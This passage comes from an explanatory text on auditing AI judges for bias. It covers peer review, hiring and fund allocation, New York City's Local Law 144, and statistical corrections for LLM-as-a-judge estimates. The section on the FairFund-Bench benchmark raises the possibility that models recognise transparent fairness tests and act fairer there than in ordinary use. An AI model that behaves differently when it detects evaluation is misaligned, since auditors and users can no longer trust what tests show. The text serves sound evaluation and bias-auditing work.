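| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 | 74%, 72% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 | 72%, 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 | 70%, 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 | 61%, 67% |

Macharla Vasu's team suggests that alignment training, which developers use to make models behave well, has hidden a preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to a rating of 6 and a 30% chance to a 7, and a better affiliation shifts these to 68% and 32%. The stated rating is 6 both times, but the expected rating rises from 6.30 to 6.32, which counts as a win. The expected rating therefore breaks nearly all the ties, but a win doesn't show how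 large the difference is. When ties are excluded, the preference is about equally lopsided in both measures. The small shifts still matter to anyone who draws ratings at random from the model's probabilities or ranks papers by their expected ratings.

The audit's choice of universities is a weakness. The lower-ranked group includes the University of Lagos in Nigeria and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, and the researchers matched the authors' names to the country. Changing the university could therefore also change the author's country and apparent ethnicity, and the models may have reacted to any of the three.

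To keep geography roughly constant, Howell's team paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. The researchers took ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, and crossed the four universities with 40 names that signal gender and race. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an editor and then as a reviewer, answered each of five prompts 50 times per combination. Including some anonymous versions, the team collected 402,500 responses.

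Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with a baseline of 6.7%. Across all papers, gender and race changed no outcome by more than 0.3%. The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities lower in all three fields, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences.

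An audit with so many subgroups is likely to produce some false alarms. If a model has no bias and an auditor runs 40 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. One apparent result, that the reviewer more often rejected Black authors at prestigious universities, had a p-value of 0.027 before the correction and 0.914 after it. Another result remained significant after the correction. Relative to men at the same universities, women did worse at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections.

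The paper's headline figure is less certain. Naming any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the audit included only 500 anonymous responses to that prompt, so the difference amounts to fewer than ten rejections. The prestige effect is based on far more responses, but still on only ten papers, all of which had already passed review at a selective journal. The researchers expect larger effects on borderline papers, which is plausible but untested.

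Removing the author's name may not make a paper anonymous to a model. GPT-4o-mini could identify who had actually written six of the ten papers, probably because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify them.

They also had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% among American faculty. A model can evidently produce strong gender stereotypes about careers while a related model's paper scores barely change with the author's gender, so checking generated text for stereotypes is a poor substitute for auditing the scores.

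### Reviewers that favour machine-written papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, tested whether model reviewers prefer papers written by models. For each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions, they had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords. The latest version of the study uses reviewers from 2026.

| Reviewer | Average score, human | Average score, machine | Accepted, human | Accepted, machine |
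|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

Family bias can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 favoured the DeepSeek papers by more than DeepSeek's own model did. The result is more troubling because the machine-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run. To save money, the researchers had the model predict its results and capped each claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper.

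The two papers in a pair have different content, so the machine-written ones could have been better. To check, 13 people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the machine-written one in 10, with three ties. This is weak evidence that the human papers were better, since chance alone could easily produce a split of 17 to 10. The researchers also picked the 15 pairs in which the model reviewer had favoured the machine-written paper most, where it was most likely to have made a mistake. The check therefore doesn't show how often experts and models would disagree over all 100 pairs.

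In another of their experiments, which comes closer to a matched pair, a model rewrote parts of the human papers while keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text. Some of that increase may be a fair reward for clearer prose.

The researchers also compared papers that expose failures or risks of AI with papers that propose new methods, matching papers that had received the same score from human reviewers. The model reviewers scored the critical papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

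### Why audits of hiring contradict each other

Audits of hiring disagree on whom the models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tabulates eight earlier audits, most of them about employment. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) and Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities. An and colleagues (2024), Armstrong and colleagues (2024), Lippens (2024) and Salinas and colleagues (2025) found the opposite.

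Two other audits had mixed results. When Nghiem and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B to choose among several candidates, the models preferred those with female names. When the models proposed a salary for one candidate at a time, they offered women less than equally qualified men. An and colleagues (2025) had models compare several candidates and found that they favored women but penalized Black men.

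Lukk suspected that the format of an audit could determine its result, so the benchmark varies the format while keeping the models and the kind of request the same. It consists of 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signal one of four races and one of two genders. Fourteen models judged the appeals in three formats: rating a single appeal from 1 to 5, ranking several, and dividing $10,000 among several.

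The shared prompts also come in two versions. In the transparent version, the appeals are identical except for the name. In the disguised version, each appeal has a different story, and the names rotate so that every group gets every story equally often across the set.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating one appeal | Compared with white claimants: Black +0.09 points, Hispanic +0.06, Asian +0.05 |
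| Ranking several | Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.044 lower (possibly chance), no clear effect for Black claimants |
| Dividing money, transparent | Average gap of $36 by race and $25 by gender |
| Dividing money, disguised | Average gap of $121 by race and $102 by gender |

Asian claimants did slightly better than white ones when the models rated appeals one at a time, but slightly worse when the models ranked them. All these effects are small. A gap of $121 is about 5% of the $2,500 each person would get if $10,000 were split equally among four people. The reason for needing help mattered much more. People who had caused their own hardship got $469 less on average than people hit by outside events, and those with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism got another $691 less.

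Format does not explain the contradiction in the earlier audits as well as Lukk suggests. According to Lukk's table, the two audits that found a preference for minorities and the four that found the opposite all showed the models one candidate at a time. Part of the disagreement may come from the models, since three of the four unfavourable audits covered only GPT-3.5 and other models of that period. But Salinas's team tested some of the same models as Gaebler's and got the opposite result, so the wording of the prompts and the jobs probably matter too.

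The gap between transparent and disguised prompts has a clearer cause. In transparent prompts, where appeals differed only in a name that signalled race or gender, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised prompts it did so only 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender. The models may recognise a fairness test and behave accordingly, or transparent prompts may resemble bias tests from their training, which would produce the same behaviour without any such recognition. Lukk also offers a more charitable reading, that equal shares are simply the right answer to identical appeals. The models don't treat all near-identical appeals this way, since they rarely split the money equally when appeals differed only in the reason for needing help.

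Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction, so chance differences add up instead of canceling out. There are no chance differences when a model gives everyone the same amount, but varied stories produce some even if the model is fair. The disguised figure is still the better guide to ordinary use, because real applicants rarely submit identical applications. An auditor who relies only on bare name swaps may pass a model that treats groups differently in practice.

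### Dialect and second-language writing

A name is a weak signal of identity, and a model judge may react more strongly to how a person writes. Lukk cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models expressed positive attitudes when explicitly discussing African Americans but associated speakers of African American dialect with highly negative traits. Training on human preferences seemed to widen this difference.

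A matched pair for dialect consists of two essays with the same argument and evidence, one in standard English and one in the dialect. For second-language writers, an auditor can take a native speaker's essay and add errors typical of, say, a Spanish speaker. Both designs require the auditor to edit the text, a difficulty that name swaps avoid. If the rubric awards marks for grammar, some difference between the two scores is correct.

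When an auditor adds second-language errors to a text, a rubric with separate marks for language and content helps. The language mark may fall, but the content mark should stay the same, and any drop in it measures bias. A reader should first compare the two versions to confirm that the edits didn't change the argument. Even then, the result applies only to the features the auditor added, and real second-language writing varies much more than a fixed set of errors.

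### Blame for the same conduct

Models also judge people's behaviour when users ask for advice. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has treated someone badly, for example by diverting shared money or taking credit for a colleague's work. Each scenario had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models replied, and another model call scored the replies for blame, empathy and severity.

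All ten models were harsher on men in scenarios about couples. GPT-5.4 placed full blame on 90.2% of male narrators and 67.9% of female narrators, and the average gap across the models was about 23 percentage points. In scenarios about work and public life, the average gap was about 6 points.

The smaller figure better isolates the effect of the narrator's gender, because the scenarios about work and public life changed nothing else. In the scenarios about couples, the researchers also changed the partner's gender, so a man always wronged a woman and a woman always wronged a man. The models may have been reacting to the victim's gender. Some of these scenarios also involve physical coercion, which is arguably more dangerous when a man does it to a woman, because men are stronger on average.

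The scoring may also be biased, because Gemini-3-Pro rated the replies and was itself one of the ten models that were harsher on men. If a reply showed that the narrator was a man, Gemini-3-Pro may have rated the same sentence as more accusing. Replacing gendered words in the replies before scoring them would remove this risk.

### Selection rates in real decisions

An employer that wants to know how its screening tool treated last year's applicants has no matched pairs, since each person applied once under one name. The usual approach is to compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the tool lets through. The impact ratio is

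impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool selects 60 men (30%) and 33 women (22%). The impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact, so the tool fails the test.

With so few people, the ratio is uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.51 to 1.06, so a tool that selects men and women at the same rate could produce this result. At a large employer, however, a ratio of 0.85 passes the rule even when there are enough people to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

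The impact ratio is demographic parity written as a fraction, and it has the same weakness. Even a perfect judge of the 200 essays in the first section would have a ratio of only 0.57. A low ratio is a reason to investigate. The groups may differ in their qualifications, the tool may be using a criterion irrelevant to the job, or the judge's errors may create the gap. A comparison with human labels can help show whether the judge's errors are responsible.

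### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers automated tools that make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* objects to the term "bias audit" because the law covers only these groups and only this one kind of bias. The law does not require audits for age or disability bias. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.50 after publishing the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

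Many tools produce a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss a larger gap among the highest scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of that group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is about 0.66.

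In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list the main problems: the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records, seldom looked for violations on its own initiative, and reviewed the published audits poorly. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

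The agency now has more staff and money, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advised companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools.

At the federal level, by contrast, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that final action is projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The city's audits would continue, since they use the ratio without the four-fifths threshold. Illinois has gone further than requiring an audit. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in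 employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### How many cases an audit needs

For selection rates p in groups A and B, with n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

If both rates are near 30%, an auditor needs about 650 people per group to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 4,000 per group for 2 points. A matched-pair audit needs far fewer texts. With the essay scores from the start of this section, about 154 essays are enough to measure an effect to within half a mark out of 100.

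The cases in an audit also have to resemble those the model scores in use. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) divided a set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. Each auditor measured how much more often a model flagged comments about one religious group than about another. When the auditors held similar mixes of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the mixes were very different, that span was 1.81, and many estimates had the wrong sign.

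Biswas and colleagues recommend adding up the counts from all the auditors before computing the rates. This gives the correct rates for the combined population, but the gap between groups can differ from the gap at every individual employer. Suppose one firm has 90 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, and its tool passes half of each group. Another firm has 10 applicants from A and 90 from B, and its tool passes a tenth of each. Each tool passes both groups at the same rate, but together they pass 46% of group A and 14% of group B, because more people from group A applied to the less selective firm. Auditors should therefore check the rates at each employer as well as the combined rates.

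Every query to a commercial model costs money, and an auditor can save queries by choosing them well. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, start with a large pool of texts whose correct labels and groups they already know. They measure a gap in ranking accuracy, where a group's accuracy is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. (A positive case might be a toxic comment, or a biography that belongs to the profession in question.) Their method repeats four steps:

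1. Query the model on a small batch of texts.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest.
3. Take the midpoint between the two gaps as the estimate.
4. Choose the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most as the next batch.

The researchers first tested this on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased. The method needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling balanced by group needed 5,956. With GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to professions, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling 1,748. The difference shrinks when the auditor needs less precision. To get within 0.05 on the biographies, the method needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling 212.

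GPT-4.1-mini's true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.05 would be larger than the gap itself, and even an error of 0.02 might hide it. The researchers knew the true gap, so they could see when the estimate had become accurate enough, but a real auditor would have to rely on the distance between the two stand-ins. The method reduces the number of queries but not the amount of labelling, because it requires the correct label and the group of every text in the pool before it starts. It also doesn't measure selection rates, so an auditor working under Local Law 144 would still have to compute the impact ratios separately.

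## Comparing the judge with human labels and correcting its average

Suppose a judge passes 60% of the essays from group A and 40% of those from group B. To find out whether the judge's errors created the gap, an evaluator can have human raters mark a sample of the essays that the judge has also marked. This sample, the calibration set, shows how often the judge passes essays that the raters fail and fails essays that they pass, so the evaluator can correct the pass rates without having every essay marked by hand. The correction applies only to averages and does not identify which verdicts were wrong. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, although they depend on who the raters were and may be wrong about one group.

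### Why the raw pass rate is wrong

Let θ be the true share of good essays, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes some of the good essays and, by mistake, some of the bad ones, so its expected pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades 1,000 essays, half of them good. It passes 450 of the 500 good essays and 150 of the 500 bad ones, so its pass rate is 60% when the true rate is 50%.

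Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. For this judge, the threshold is 75%. The judge would pass 42% of the essays if 20% were good and 84% if 90% were good, so a true difference of 70 points would appear as 42. A judge with fixed error rates multiplies every true difference by J, which is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 here.

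Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, the true rate.

The denominator is Youden's J, so a low J magnifies errors in the raw pass rate. A one-point error becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 5 points when J is 0.2. When J is zero, no formula can recover the true rate from the judge's verdicts. For marks with more than two levels, the same method uses a table of how often the judge gives each mark to items with each true mark.

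### How precise the corrected rate is

An evaluator has to estimate sensitivity from the m₁ good essays in the calibration set and specificity from the m₀ bad ones. With n further essays that only the judge has marked, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

(1/J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ]

If the judge marks 1,000 essays and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad ones, the standard error in the example is 0.052, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

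This simple interval can be unreliable in small samples. Lee's team therefore adds one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, adds about two of each to the count used to estimate the pass rate, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never did, except where the raw rate was close to the true rate.

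Having the judge mark more essays reduces only the first term under the square root. Even with an unlimited number, the margin in the example would be 9 points instead of 10. Further improvement has to come from human labels, and Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing them between bad and good items:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) ]

A pilot sample, with perhaps ten labels of each kind, gives rough estimates of the error rates. With a raw pass rate of 60%, the rule divides 200 labels into 107 bad essays and 93 good ones, which is hardly better than an equal split. With a pass rate of 84%, the split is about 50 bad and 150 good, because when few essays are bad, how the judge scores them has little effect on the average. Nobody knows which essays are bad until a rater has marked them, so the rule is easiest to follow with an archive of essays that already have human marks.

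In this example, raters' marks alone on 200 randomly drawn essays would give a margin of 7 points, narrower than the corrected judge's 10. Lee's team worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a narrower margin than human labels alone, assuming that the judge can mark an unlimited number of items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are good. At 0.90, the correction is better only if between 17% and 83% of items are good.

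None of seven judges met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. These tests date from May 2026, and newer judges may do better. The correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models with similar win rates.

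### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the calibration set is a random sample of the essays, the share of its essays that the raters passed is more direct evidence, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses it too.

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 essays. Raters and the judge both mark another 200 essays drawn at random from the same pool, and the raters pass 52% of them while the judge passes 61%. The calculation has three steps:

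1. Start with the judge's pass rate on the large set, 60%.
2. Find how much the judge's rate exceeds the raters' rate on the calibration set, which is 61% − 52% = 9 points.
3. Subtract this excess, which leaves 51%.

In symbols, with y for the raters' pass rate on the calibration set,

θ = p(large set) − [p(calibration set) − y]

The evaluator doesn't need to know the sensitivity or the specificity, and the same subtraction works for marks on a scale. But a poor judge adds noise, and the result can then be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

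θ = y + λ × [p(large set) − p(calibration set)]

This version starts from the raters' 52%. The judge passed slightly more of the calibration essays than of the large set, so the calibration essays were probably a little better than average, and the estimate should come down. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and an estimate of 51%, while a weight of 0 ignores the judge and leaves 52%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the best weight that can be rewritten as

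λ = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

where m is the size of the calibration set. For the judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.52, and the estimate is 51.5%. As J falls to zero, so does the weight. A useless judge therefore does no harm here, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction breaks down.

The table compares the methods when half the essays are good, using the variance formulas in Chen's paper. Each estimate uses 200 randomly sampled human labels, and all but the first also use 1,000 essays that only the judge has marked. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

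| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity and specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 | ±4.8 |
| PPI | ±6.8 | ±4.4 |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 | ±4.0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the calibration set is a random sample of the items. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any such method can achieve. For marks on a scale, other methods can do better, because a single weight only captures a straight-line relationship between the judge's marks and the human marks. Estimating the average human mark separately for each mark the judge gives is more flexible, and could help with judges that compress the scale, as those that marked the American school essays did.

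### When the calibration set comes from somewhere else

PPI loses its advantage when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad work from the set being evaluated. Suppose raters marked last year's essays, of which 75% were good, and the judge is now marking this year's, of which 50% are good. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge would have passed 75% of last year's essays, the same share as the raters, and would pass 60% of this year's. PPI would leave the 60% uncorrected, because the judge's pass rate matched the raters' last year. Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

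Lee and colleagues present this as a reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased as the share of good items in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%, while PPI did not. This result assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set and the set being evaluated. If this year's bad essays are more fluent than last year's, for example, the judge may miss more of them, which would make the correction wrong.

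The assumption becomes more demanding when an evaluator uses one calibration set to compare several models, because the judge must then make errors at the same rates on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when it does not. Suppose the judge's true rates for one model are q₁′ and q₀′, but the evaluator uses the shared values q₁ and q₀. Putting the model's actual pass rate into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

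error in θ = [θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J

where J comes from the shared values. A low J therefore magnifies any mismatch. Reusing a single calibration set with PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that the weight would have to be 1/J to remove the bias, and the method then becomes Rogan–Gladen again.

The judge's error rates are likely to differ between models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can even reverse a ranking when it marks answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a better model gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so it gives the weaker model 95 and the better model 90.

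Fiedler's real example uses MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It compares the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
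| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind. The shared correction more than doubled this error, and its interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the better model, though it overstated the lead by a factor of three. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

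Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a difference too large to be chance, so the check gives a clear reason to distrust the shared correction. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that chance could explain, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. A calibration set may therefore be too small to detect a difference in error rates that is large enough to distort the comparison.

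### Correcting the gap between groups

The same mistake can occur in comparisons between groups of people. The judge in the earlier example passed 60% of group A's essays and 40% of group B's. Suppose that the groups are the same size and that half the essays in each are good. The judge is lenient towards A, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and strict towards B, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9.

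| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates (0.8 and 0.8) | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The pooled correction gives (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.67 for group A and (0.40 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.33 for group B. It widens the gap because it treats the raw 20-point gap as a real difference that the judge has shrunk to 60% of its size. The average over both groups is still exactly right at 50%, so checking the overall pass rate would not reveal the error. With separate error rates, group B's figure becomes (0.40 + 0.90 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50.

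Comparing J between the groups would not reveal the problem either, because J is 0.6 in both. A judge that is lenient towards one group and strict towards the other can have the same J for each. An auditor has to compare each of the two rates between the groups, which is a test for equalised odds. Fiedler's checklist for reports includes both rates as well as J.

In their conference poster, Lee and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for judges whose errors depend on a feature such as answer length. The evaluator divides the items into strata, in this case bands of length, then estimates the judge's error rates and corrects the pass rate within each band, and finally averages the corrected rates. To compare groups, an auditor would treat each group as a stratum and skip the averaging.

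Correcting the group averages, even perfectly, doesn't change individual students' verdicts. In this example, the correction shows the university that the groups did equally well, but the judge has still failed 30% of the good essays in group B and 10% of those in group A. Correcting individual verdicts requires other methods.

Group-specific correction also needs many more labels, because each group needs its own. If each group has 100 random human labels and 1,000 essays marked only by the judge, the 95% margin of error on the gap is 19 points with Rogan–Gladen, 14 with human labels alone and 11 with PPI++. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 human labels per group without the judge, or about 480 with PPI++ and unlimited judge-marked essays. A random sample of 200 applicants would include only about 10 from a group that makes up 5% of the pool, far too few for a separate estimate.

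Ruling out implausible error rates can steady estimates from small samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within ranges computed from the human labels. If the judge passed 9 of 10 good items, for example, the method would keep the judge's estimated sensitivity between about 71% and 94%. This reduces noise but introduces some bias. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when the method also estimated separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence.

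Shen's team did not test the method on demographic groups. An evaluator applying it to a small group might set the permitted ranges from everyone's labels. This would bring back part of the error from the pooled correction if the judge treats that group differently.

### Labels that are not a random sample

Raters often concentrate on cases that look doubtful, which is a sensible way to find mistakes but can make the corrected average badly wrong. In the original example, the judge passed 600 of the 1,000 essays and failed 400. Suppose the raters check all 400 failed essays but only 100 of those that passed. They would find about 50 good essays among the failed ones, and 75 good and 25 bad among the 100 that passed.

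Of the 125 good essays they saw, the judge had passed 75, so its sensitivity looks like 60% when it is really 90%. It had failed 350 of the 375 bad ones, so its specificity looks like 93% when it is really 70%. With these figures, Rogan–Gladen estimates the true pass rate at 100% and PPI estimates it at 65%, but it is still 50%.

The evaluator can correct the error rates by weighting each label by the inverse of its essay's chance of selection. A passed essay had a one-in-six chance of being checked, so each checked one counts six times. This turns the 75 good and 25 bad essays back into 450 and 150, and both error rates are then correct. The method works only if the evaluator knows the selection probabilities and every essay had some chance of selection.

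Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use such weights to spend labels where they are most useful. If π is the chance that a human rates an item, the item's contribution to the average is the judge's score when no human rates it, and otherwise

judge's score + (human score − judge's score) / π

The best π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on items of that kind, up to a maximum of 1. Humans therefore rate a larger share of the items on which the judge tends to make large errors. The gain depends on predicting where the judge is likely to be wrong, and the team describes imperfect estimates of this uncertainty as a practical obstacle.

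Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a test for whether to use the judge at all. If its mean squared error is greater than the variance of the human scores, humans should rate everything. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge is worth using only if it disagrees with the raters on less than a fraction θ(1 − θ) of the items, where θ is the share of good items. The limit is 25% when half the items are good, but only 7% when 92.5% are good. It is slightly stricter if the judge's cost matters. The test applies when the judge gets full weight, as in ordinary PPI. A judge that fails it could still help if given a smaller weight.

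Public rankings of chatbots have a related problem, because the platforms often use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines PPI with inverse-probability weights to correct for this. It proves that a platform must keep making some comparisons at random unless its judge is perfect, though a better judge reduces the number of random comparisons needed. In simulations, the method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53%.

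Weights can't help if one kind of label is missing altogether. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, describe reviewers who confirm good outputs and leave the rest unmarked. Without confirmed bad outputs, an evaluator can't estimate specificity. Zhang's team instead looks for unmarked outputs that resemble the confirmed ones, which works only if the outputs humans would approve share recognisable features.

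### How many labels a judge can save

A judge's value can be expressed as the number of extra human labels that would give the same precision. According to Dorner and colleagues, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of random labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a ρ² of 0.375 when half the essays are good, so the factor is 1.6. With its help, 200 labels can do the work of at most 320.

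Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many answers it marks.

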